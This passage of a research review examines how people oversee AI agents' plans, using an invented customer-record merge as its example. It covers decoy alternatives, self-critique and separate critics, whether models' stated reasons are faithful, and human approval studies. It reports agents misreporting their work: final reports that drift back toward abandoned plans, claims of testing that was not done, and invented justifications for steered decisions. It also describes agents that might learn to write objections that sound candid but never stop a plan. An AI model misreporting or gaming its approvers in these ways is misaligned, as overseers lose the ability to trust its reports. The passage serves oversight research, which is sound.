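Rejected alternatives can influence the manager without any argument. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) examines how people's choice between two products changes when they see a third that is clearly worse than one of them. Hardly anyone should choose this third product, the decoy, but its presence can make people more likely to choose the better product it resembles. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

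Here is a choice of that kind for the merge, with invented figures:

| | Staff time | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete the duplicates tonight** | 2 hours | 95% |
| **Flag them for staff** | 60 hours | 99% |
| **Delete them with an older matching rule** | 5 hours | 90% |

Deleting tonight saves time and flagging is more accurate, so the manager has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth 58 hours of work. The older rule shouldn't affect that decision, because it is slower and less accurate than deleting tonight and nobody has a reason to choose it. But its presence makes deleting tonight look like a clear winner, because deleting tonight beats it on both time and accuracy, while flagging beats it only on accuracy.

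If 50 of 100 managers would choose to delete when they saw only the first two options, no more than 50 should choose it when they see all three. Adding an option shouldn't make an existing one more popular, a principle theorists call regularity. Huber and colleagues found violations in which the option that resembled the decoy became more popular.

Later researchers have disagreed about how common the effect is. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when products were described with numbers, but generally not when pictures or direct experience replaced the numbers. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried to produce it 91 times and got a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that same year, in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*, that it should appear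 only under certain conditions, such as when people notice that the decoy is worse and don't already have a strong preference.

The dispute is only slightly reassuring here, because a plan proposal that compares its options in a table of figures uses the format in which the effect has been most reliable, and a manager new to the problem may have no strong preference. But she is deciding whether to approve a plan the agent has already recommended, and these experiments did not test that kind of decision.

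An agent could produce decoys without intending to mislead. While drafting a plan, it may try several variants of the same idea, and the ones it drops will often be worse than the final plan in every respect. If it lists them honestly as rejected alternatives, the manager sees no serious rival to the plan. Hirt and Markman found that a hopeless alternative did not make people reconsider, which suggests that such a list would not help. The attraction effect suggests that it could do harm by making the plan look better than it would alone.

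Most decoys would disappear if the agent had to list only alternatives that beat the plan in some respect, and name that respect. Flagging passes this test because it is more accurate, but the older matching rule fails. The test doesn't show whether the agent's stated reason for rejecting flagging was what actually led it to choose deletion.

### Better plans before anyone reads them

An agent that looks for faults can repair them before the manager sees the proposal, so she can benefit even if she skips the objections section.

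In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried an early form of this, called anticipatory reflection, with GPT-4. Before each action on a website, the agent had to complete the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". It stored the answer as a backup and returned to it if the first action failed. The agent succeeded on 23.5 per cent of 812 web tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent for a rival method that also searched through alternatives and 19.8 per cent for a simpler planner.

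The lead over the rival is only six or seven tasks. The gain in efficiency was clearer, as the agent revised its whole plan 45 per cent less often than the rival. The agent was prompted for an alternative, but not for any reason why its first choice might be wrong. The method also depends on the agent being able to go back, which it can do on a shopping site but not after deleting customer records without a backup.

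Criticism seems to help more when the agent has something definite to check. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Each move has preconditions, such as having nothing on top of the block to be moved. The model went through its plan one move at a time, checked the preconditions and worked out where the blocks would be next. If it found a fault, it wrote a new plan. Earlier researchers had found that models approved too many of their own faulty plans, but here the share of correct plans rose from 49.8 to 89.3 per cent.

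A merge rarely has such complete rules, but the company could supply some. The agent can check a precondition such as "Before deleting a record, confirm that a backup exists." "Confirm that both records belong to one person" is harder to check, because someone first has to decide what counts as proof.

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing an agent that runs its own pre-mortem. The system reviews a plan before the agent carries it out, and revises the plan if it finds a problem. The review compares the plan with a short list of planning errors from the agent's earlier attempts at other tasks, such as not checking an answer against every condition in the question, whereas Klein's method assumes that the plan has failed. If the agent gets stuck, it can make a new plan and review that one too.

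The table shows the results on GAIA, a test of 165 practical research tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the model.

| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| **Agent without PreFlect** | 46.1% |
| **PreFlect without the list of errors** | 50.3% |
| **PreFlect without new plans along the way** | 51.5% |
| **Full PreFlect** | 58.2% |

The full system completed about 20 more tasks than the plain agent and cost 18 per cent more to run. Most of the gain disappeared without the list of errors, which suggests that just telling the agent to think about what could go wrong would achieve much less. A company could make a similar list from its own past merges.

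PreFlect flagged 74 per cent of the plans it reviewed as risky. That rate is tolerable when the agent simply revises the plan, because an unnecessary revision takes little computing time. But if the manager received a warning on three plans out of four, she would soon learn to ignore the warnings. An agent may therefore need a lower threshold for revising its plan than for warning the person who approves it.

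Revision also makes the objections section harder to interpret. An agent that has fixed every serious fault will have only harmless objections left to report, and so will an agent that never noticed the serious faults. The manager could more easily tell these two cases apart if the section also recorded what the agent had changed, for example: "I first planned to delete the duplicates, but the matching rule may confuse different people at one address with each other, so I now flag them instead."

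### Giving the job to a separate critic

If a model criticises its own work badly, another model could write the objections. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with checking by a separate model, using seven coding models. In some designs, the agent had to recheck its own work when it tried to finish. In others, a separate, low-cost model started with a fresh context, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent for repair.

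These are the best results for each arrangement, compared with the same agents without added checking. The costs are ranges for that type of design.

| | Command-line tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent rechecks its own work** | +6.0 points, at 1.60 to 1.76 times the cost | +6.2 points, at 1.48 to 1.56 times the cost |
| **Separate critic** | +9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the cost | +6.6 points, at 1.00 to 1.04 times the cost |

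On software repairs, the critic was hardly more accurate than the best self-check, but much cheaper. It was more useful on the command-line tasks. In one task, an agent wrote a rule for finding dates in a log, tested it and declared the job finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the computer's address, and the rule missed the date. The agent had tested only the arrangement it had in mind when writing the rule.

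The experiment doesn't show why the critic did better, because the critic was a different model, had different instructions and started afresh. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that the fresh start could account for some of the difference, and a company could give the same model a fresh start. In addition, Zhang and colleagues tested finished work, which a critic can run. A critic can't run a merge before it happens, although it could try the matching rule on a copy of the records.

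They also tried showing the critic the agent's full working history as well as the task and the changes. This did not consistently help, and it made the results worse on a set of visual tasks. For the merge, a company might start by giving the critic the request, the plan and the data, without the agent's arguments for the plan.

The proposer still has one advantage, a record of the options it considered, so it could list the alternatives. The critic would write the objections and add any serious alternative the proposer left out. The critic would also have to send the manager any objection the proposer has not resolved, unlike GitHub's Rubber Duck, which reports to the agent.

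If the agent can add a reassuring paragraph under each of the critic's objections, the manager is again reading a refutational message, and the critic's independence may even make the rebuttal more convincing. The company could instead let the agent reply only with a change to the plan or the result of a check. The agent could then answer the objection about shared addresses with "I now flag these pairs instead of deleting them" or "412 of the matched pairs have different dates of birth", but not with "this is unlikely to be a problem".

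## Whether stated reasons for rejecting alternatives are the real ones

Suppose the agent lists flagging the duplicates as a rejected alternative and gives the reason "it is slower". The manager could ask whether the agent considered flagging before it settled on deletion, whether it rejected flagging because of the slowness, and whether flagging is really slower.

Whether a stated reason is true and whether it influenced the choice are separate questions. The agent might have decided to delete the duplicates because the request mentioned "getting rid of duplicates", and thought of flagging them only when the proposal needed an alternative. Flagging would still take 60 hours of staff time instead of 2, so that reason for rejecting it would be true even though it played no part in the choice. Or the agent might have rejected flagging because it wrongly assumed the customer table had no column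 for flags. That reason would be false even though it determined the choice.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what determined the model's choice. If an agent says it rejected an option for being slow, that explanation can be faithful only if the agent considered the option and its slowness contributed to the rejection. Researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people.

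A fact that the manager can check is useful whether or not it influenced the agent, just as it would be if a devil's advocate had raised it. But if she uses a stated reason to predict what the agent will do, it has to be the real one. Suppose the agent rejected flagging as too slow, and she then hires temporary staff who can review every flag in one night. If slowness was the real reason, the agent should now recommend flagging. If it wasn't, the agent may keep proposing deletions and give a different reason each time.

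### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can give reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant why they had picked it. For three pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

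Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps when they happened, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they mentioned later. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found something similar with shoppers choosing jam and tea, who detected at most a third of the swaps.

Participants who missed a swap usually had no difficulty explaining a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, so it could not have been why they chose the original. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, so they evidently still remembered their real reason. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Most people may well know why they made an ordinary choice, but a listener could not have told which explanations were real from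 how confident or detailed they were.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. Wu then tried a version on 15 language models. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one.

Nine of the models almost never accepted the false claim. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. The models had an advantage over the people because their first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only their choice at first, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still almost never accepted the claim.

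Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but pushed the model to change it, the typical model gave in 91 per cent of the time. A manager who tells the agent that flagging is obviously better may therefore get a fluent argument for flagging, whatever the agent's original reason for rejecting it. She would learn more by asking neutrally or by reading what the agent wrote before she objected.

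### Whether the agent considered the alternative

What the agent wrote earlier matters because a model may have no other record of its choice. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), experimenters told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. When they asked which one it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten because it had never made a choice that it could look up. When they instead wrote a secret choice into the conversation beforehand, the model gave it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

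The models' reasons followed the same pattern. Once a model had named an option, its explanation supported that option. If the experimenters had written down both a choice and a reason beforehand, the model gave that reason. Choosing between ten arbitrary numbers is very different from choosing between plans, which have real advantages. But the result is a good argument for having the agent record its alternatives while it is planning. If the agent doesn't have to explain why it rejected flagging until the plan is finished, it may make up a reason on the spot.

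Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. If the model compares flagging with deletion in its trace before reaching a conclusion, that is some evidence that it considered both. However, it may have settled on deletion before it wrote the comparison.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs of this in two small open models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. They trained a probe, a simple statistical program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

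Next, they altered the models' internal activity to push them towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the direction and the set of requests. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. Without the alteration, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards using a tool, its reasoning ended with a decision to set the volume to 100.

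Such justifications were common, at least for one of the models. On one set of requests, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which the push had made that model use a tool. In 53 of them, the judges found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the new decision. The experiment shows that a trace can read like deliberation when something else has changed the decision. It can't show how often models rationalise ordinary choices, because nobody pushes an agent this way in ordinary use.

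*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that on some tasks a probe could read the final answer before the reasoning began. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied when a model should intervene, a probe could read the decision of a model that reasoned before answering only near the end of its reasoning. Before that, the probe did little better than a prediction from the text alone. A model that answered without reasoning had settled its decision by the end of the prompt.

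This fits a 2025 finding by Xiong and colleagues, cited by Esakkiraja and colleagues, that reasoning drafts were only selectively faithful. A trace is therefore worth keeping, but a mention of flagging in it doesn't prove that the agent might have chosen to flag.

### Supplying what the rejected option lacked

Some stated reasons can be tested directly. If the agent rejected flagging because nobody was available to review the flags, the company can assign a reviewer and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applies this idea in an experiment with small open models and questions about films and people.

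In one example, Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It received short profiles of six films and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, a silent film from 1921, and gave the reason that the profile did not mention the director's death.

Rastogi then edited the profiles in four ways, and put the question again in a new conversation after each edit:

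| | Sentence supplying the missing fact | Irrelevant sentence of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| **Added to the option the model rejected** | *The Hole in the Wall* now has a director who died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* is now a season of Chilean football |
| **Added to an option the model never mentioned** | The same kind of fact, in another film's profile | The same kind of irrelevant sentence, in that other profile |

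The date came from another film's profile and was false for this one, but that doesn't affect the test because the model had complained only that the profile gave no date. Rastogi also asked again without any edit, and the models repeated their original choice all 1,264 times, so any change after an edit was due to the edit, not chance.

In this example, only adding the missing fact to the rejected film's profile changed the choice. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. The stated reason had evidently mattered, though it led the model to a film the question hadn't asked about.

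The irrelevant sentence is included because any edit might change the model's choice. The unmentioned option shows whether it matters where the edit is made. The table below gives the results for three models, first with four options per question and then with six. The first two numbers in each cell count the questions where only one of the two edits made the model choose the edited option. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, for example 25 / 7 = 3.57. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the two edits.

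| Comparison | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option** | 25 and 7, ratio 3.57 (p = .021) | 32 and 15, ratio 2.13 (p = .149) |
| **Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option** | 17 and 6, ratio 2.83 (p = .243) | 22 and 5, ratio 4.40 (p = .017) |
| **Missing fact, at the rejected option against the unmentioned one** | 34 and 18, ratio 1.89 (p = .243) | 51 and 25, ratio 2.04 (p = .035) |
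| **Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option against the unmentioned one** | 19 and 9, ratio 2.11 (p = .349) | 36 and 9, ratio 4.00 (p < .001) |

The p-values account for Rastogi's twelve comparisons. The other four comparisons came from a second group of three models, and none was significant.

The first cell is the best evidence that stated reasons have some influence on the choice. Supplying the missing fact moved the models towards the rejected option more often than an irrelevant sentence did, and the result held when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect was smaller than the odds ratio suggests. The missing fact changed the choice in only about 5 per cent more of the roughly 380 questions than the irrelevant sentence did.

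If a model keeps its choice after its stated objection to an alternative is removed, the objection may still have been real, since an option can have several faults. An agent that rejected flagging because no one was available to review the flags might still prefer deletion once a reviewer is found, because deletion is quicker. The test is therefore more informative when the choice changes.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect for the unmentioned option when each question had four options, and did not find one. The same comparison was significant with six options, but only because of one model.

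The most reliable result was that, with six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected option's profile changed the choice four times as often as adding one to the unmentioned option's profile. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, so a small disturbance could have put it ahead. Anyone who adds a fact about flagging and sees the agent switch to flagging should therefore check whether an irrelevant sentence about flagging would have had the same effect.

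The irrelevant sentences also read less naturally than the relevant ones. In the third of questions where the two were closest in naturalness, the main effect was smaller and no longer significant. The results also depended on the scoring program. An early version sometimes recorded the option a model had just rejected as its choice, and would have produced six significant results instead of four. This work is by one independent researcher, who concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

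### Reasons that the files contradict

Whether a reason is true is often the easiest of the three questions to answer, because the manager can check it against the files. Rastogi found that about 32 per cent of the models' specific rejections were false according to the evidence they were given. For example, a rejection would cite a missing date of birth when the profile gave one.

If the agent overlooked a column for flags in the same way, a database engineer could find the column in a minute. Finding such a false reason is useful even if it didn't affect the agent's choice, because it shows that the agent has misread the records it proposes to change.

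In Rastogi's pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models gave a reason for rejecting a rival option in 20.8 per cent of cases without being asked, and in 72.5 per cent when asked. They chose the right answer about 68 per cent of the time either way, and the share of false reasons hardly changed. A company that requires reasons for rejecting alternatives will therefore probably get many more of them, but it shouldn't expect the agent to make better choices as a result.

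In almost a fifth of the cases Rastogi tried to use in the main study, a model had ruled out the correct answer. So the rejected alternatives deserve some of the manager's attention even when the reasons against them sound convincing.

### What would have changed the choice

A proposal could also give a counterfactual explanation, which states the conditions under which the agent would have chosen differently, for instance "I would have recommended flagging if more than 1 in 100 matches were wrong." This would be very useful to the manager, who could have someone check 500 matches to see whether the error rate is above that threshold.

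*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify where their own predictions would change. Seven models made simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answer would change. They then asked the model to alter a house's features so that the model's own prediction would change.

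The models usually gave an alteration that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to sell for more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible house in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum for every other feature. This answer doesn't show where the boundary lies between houses o3 would price above and below $1.5 million.

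When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models made changes that were too small to do so. On a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that altered the prediction fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9 per cent of the time without that instruction and 14.9 per cent with it.

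For the merge, the first kind of answer would be "I would flag the duplicates if half the matches were wrong", which is true but not useful. The second would be "I would flag them if 1 in 1,000 were wrong", when the agent would still delete them. The second is worse because, if the manager sees that 3 in 1,000 are wrong, they might take the agent's recommendation to delete as a sign that it had found another reason for confidence. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. A company can test its agent by giving it the same merge with the stated error rate in a new conversation.

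### Whether an explanation helps predict the next choice

Even if a model can't say exactly where its choice would change, its explanation may help people predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness by how much an explanation helps with such predictions. They argue that older tests have become less informative. Many of those tests put a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model admits using it, but newer models seldom fall for the hints.

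In their test, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age. Another AI model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both guesses against that answer.

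They call the measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). It is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, predictors were right 74.00 per cent of the time without the explanation and 81.38 per cent with it:

NSG = (0.8138 − 0.7400) ÷ (1 − 0.7400) = 0.0738 ÷ 0.2600 = 28.4%

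In 1,000 predictions, the explanations would reduce errors from 260 to about 186. The NSG would be 100 per cent if they removed every error and zero if they made no difference. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. The NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the models. Part of the remaining gap is due to inconsistent answers rather than poor explanations, since no one can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different days. For one model with an NSG of 36 per cent, the researchers estimated that even an ideal predictor would have reached only 78 per cent.

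An explanation might help because it is sensible, whether or not it came from the model that made the choice. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Explanations from other models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A model's account of its own choice therefore seems to contain some information that other models don't have, but most of its value lies in what another model could have inferred.

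Some explanations were much worse than average. Between 5 and 15 per cent were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not actively intervene. With the men and women swapped, it made the car swerve into the men.

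The agent could mislead the manager in the same way. It might write that it rejected flagging to save staff time, then recommend flagging for a supplier database where the review would take even longer. She could not detect this from the first proposal, because the stated reason was sensible.

Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one (average NSG 6 per cent) and most on diabetes predictions (43 per cent). On the dilemmas, some models' explanations made predictions worse. This matters for plans because weighing staff time against the risk of deleting real customers is partly a question of values. However, all the questions in the study had two possible answers, and nobody has shown that the results apply to long plans or to human readers.

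Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations with full reasoning traces from the Qwen 3 models. The explanations helped the predictors more, although the traces were more than five times as long. The manager may therefore lose little by reading a short list of reasons instead of the whole trace, as long as the company keeps the trace in case someone needs to investigate a decision.

### When an explanation is better treated as an argument

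Some researchers doubt that tests like these can establish faithfulness at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model may give different answers to the same question, and that removing a comma can change its answer. If a researcher edits a question and the answer changes, the edit may have mattered for reasons unrelated to the explanation, as with Rastogi's irrelevant sentences. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret too, because the model may have ignored the edited text and answered from what it learned in training.

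Tests of faithfulness also rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions vary between tasks and models. A company should therefore be wary of a supplier's claim that an agent's explanations are faithful unless the supplier says which test it used and on what kind of decision.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate rather than a report of how the model reached its decision. This suits an objections section because the manager mainly needs to know whether an objection is sound.

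Yet the same paper says that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". That is too strong for objections the manager can check, but the warning is right about reasons she can't check and reasons she relies on to predict the agent's later plans. For example, "I rejected flagging because it is slower" may be true of this merge but still be a poor guide to what the agent will do in the next one.

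When a prediction matters, the company can run a version of the supplied-fact test that allows for these criticisms. Suppose the agent rejected flagging because no staff were free to review the flags. The company could give it the same request in 20 new conversations with a sentence saying two people are free, and in another 20 with a sentence of similar length about the staff canteen. If the agent recommended flagging 14 times in the first set and twice in the second, the lack of staff probably influenced its original choice. If it recommended flagging about equally often in both, the company should not count on more staff to change the agent's plans. This is too much work for a single merge, but it may be worthwhile for an agent that proposes hundreds.

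## How people review the plans of AI agents

Someone who has to approve hundreds of an agent's plans already has a routine for reviewing them and shortens it wherever possible. An objections section would become part of that routine.

### Plans, actions and finished work

The manager could approve the agent's plan for the merge before it starts, approve each action as the agent reaches it, or check the merged database the next morning. Reviewing the plan is the only option that lets her reject the whole approach before the agent has done any of it. If she approves each action, she sees exactly what is about to happen, but a deletion that belongs to a bad plan can look harmless by itself. If she waits until the next morning, the records may already be gone.

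Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers put most of their effort in before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

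Some of them already argue with the plan, for instance by asking the agent why it needs two classes (units of code) instead of one. An objections section would answer questions they are used to asking. But they are heavy users, and 12 of them work at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Other approvers may be less inquisitive. In another interview study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners' attention varied with the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. Several skipped the agents' displayed reasoning because it took too long to read, and they might well skip objections too.

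### A flawed plan that looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can change an agent's plan. In a simulation, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into one action. About half the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half of all participants could approve, correct or replace each action.

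The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. They scored plans from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the plan covered everything the task needed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Ranges in the table cover two groups, one of which controlled the agent's actions.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | People who trusted it, when they couldn't edit it | Average score after people edited it | Correct results with no human involvement |
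|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange currency** | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| **Pay a credit card** | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% |
| **Book a TV repair** | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
| **Set alarms** | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
| **Book flights** | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
| **Plan a trip to Japan** | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

Averaged over the tasks, 87 per cent of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the sound ones, and the same share trusted the flawed ones. If trusting a plan had meant approving it, their approval would hardly have depended on whether the plan was sound.

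The last column makes some of that trust look more reasonable. The credit-card plan was flawed, but the agent usually got the right result anyway. The currency plan is the clearest failure, since it never worked unless somebody changed it. It put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the agent skipped one. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan made sense to an ordinary reader. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not compare plausible plans with implausible ones.

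Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They improved the currency plan, and correct results rose from none to between 10 and 13 per cent. But they made the repair plan and all three sound plans worse. Editing did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better, and planning with the agent was more demanding and frustrating than letting it plan alone.

Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could correct the agent's actions, 22 to 23 per cent got a correct result, compared with 3 to 6 per cent of those who couldn't.

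An objections section might have helped most with the currency plan, because people could repair it and only needed to know what was wrong. The agent could have written, "Step 2 contains two exchanges, and I can make only one per step." The section would have helped less with the trip, unless the agent had foreseen its own mistake. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and people may trust a newer agent more, with better reason.

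### Taking the plan for the work

Five of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews also used the plan to review finished work, treating it as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what happened in between. This saves a lot of time, since a plan may fill a page and the code thousands of lines, but it works only if the agent follows the plan.

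Agents don't always follow their plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the plans with the top score still ended in a wrong result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that when agents depart from their plans, their final reports drift back towards the plan. Suppose the manager approves a plan to flag the duplicates, but the agent finds no column for flags and deletes them instead. If it reports that it "dealt with the duplicates as planned", comparing the plan with the report would falsely reassure her. She would need a log of what the agent did, ideally with any actions that weren't in the plan marked.

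Agents can also claim more in their reports than they checked. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. An agent that answers an objection with "I tested this" may also be claiming more than its test showed.

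The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The last shortcut matters most for the merge, because a manager of customer data may know very little about matching rules.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to how software behaved. Each change contradicted the documentation, but the software's existing tests still passed. They designed the changes to get past the tests, so the result shows that tests can miss such faults but not how often they do. The agent's morning check on the merge can miss them too.

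### Pointing people to the problem

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. When people miss faults like this, the obvious remedy is to point them out.

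The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and people approve plausible plans for the same reason.

For the third study, the researchers added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. These lists resemble an objections section, although they concern finished work. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half of them with the lists and half with only the ordinary record.

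| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 73% | 77% |
| **Average time to identify a wrong answer as wrong** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| **Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7** | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the lists, people found errors faster but made only two more correct judgments out of 48. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. People could also use a browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

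Misplaced confidence may have risen because the lists, though written by hand by the researchers, followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a green tick beside it. An objections section written by the proposing agent could mislead in the same way. That is another reason to ask the manager about shared addresses, as Ghosh and colleagues' results suggested, instead of only listing the point among the agent's assumptions.

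Someone has to choose which of a plan's assumptions deserve a reviewer's attention. Sun and colleagues study consequential ambiguities, gaps in a request that an agent fills with a choice that could change the outcome. "Remove the duplicates" contains one because it doesn't specify what counts as a duplicate. The researchers added a review procedure to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to look for such gaps before a plan runs. In one case, a plan included two measures of success but didn't specify which mattered more, so Codex asked the user, who chose one.

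That is one of five demonstrations, all based on known problems, and Codex mentioned none of the problems without the review. A harder test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. Eight models read the record up to that point and tried to name the decision. The best average score for matching it was about 0.52 out of 1. The models had been told that every session contained such a decision, which made the task easier than reviewing plans that may have nothing wrong with them.

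### Approval fatigue and lost skills

A manager who is repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's changes could start to pay less attention within a morning. She may have already approved 60 harmless changes when the agent proposes one that deletes customer records. Because this request appears in the same window with the same button, she could approve it out of habit.

If the agent has been right 300 times in a row, it makes sense for the reviewer to read its routine proposals faster, so a quick approval doesn't prove that she is tired. It would be worrying if she read the merge just as fast.

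Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also does lasting damage to the supervisor's skills. When an agent does the work, the person supervising it has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task. A manager who has spent a year approving merges may no longer remember what a bad one looks like, and would be least prepared when a rare, serious fault occurred. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industrial plants in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

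Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, tired approvers will teach it to write plans that are easy to approve. An agent trained this way might learn to write objections that sound candid but never stop a plan.

Their position paper supports some claims better than others. It cites studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration, but the feedback loop is a prediction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the step from industrial plants to software agents as an analogy, not something researchers have measured. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews don't supply the missing evidence. They spoke to each developer only once, so the interviews can show that people take shortcuts but not that their judgement has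 got worse.

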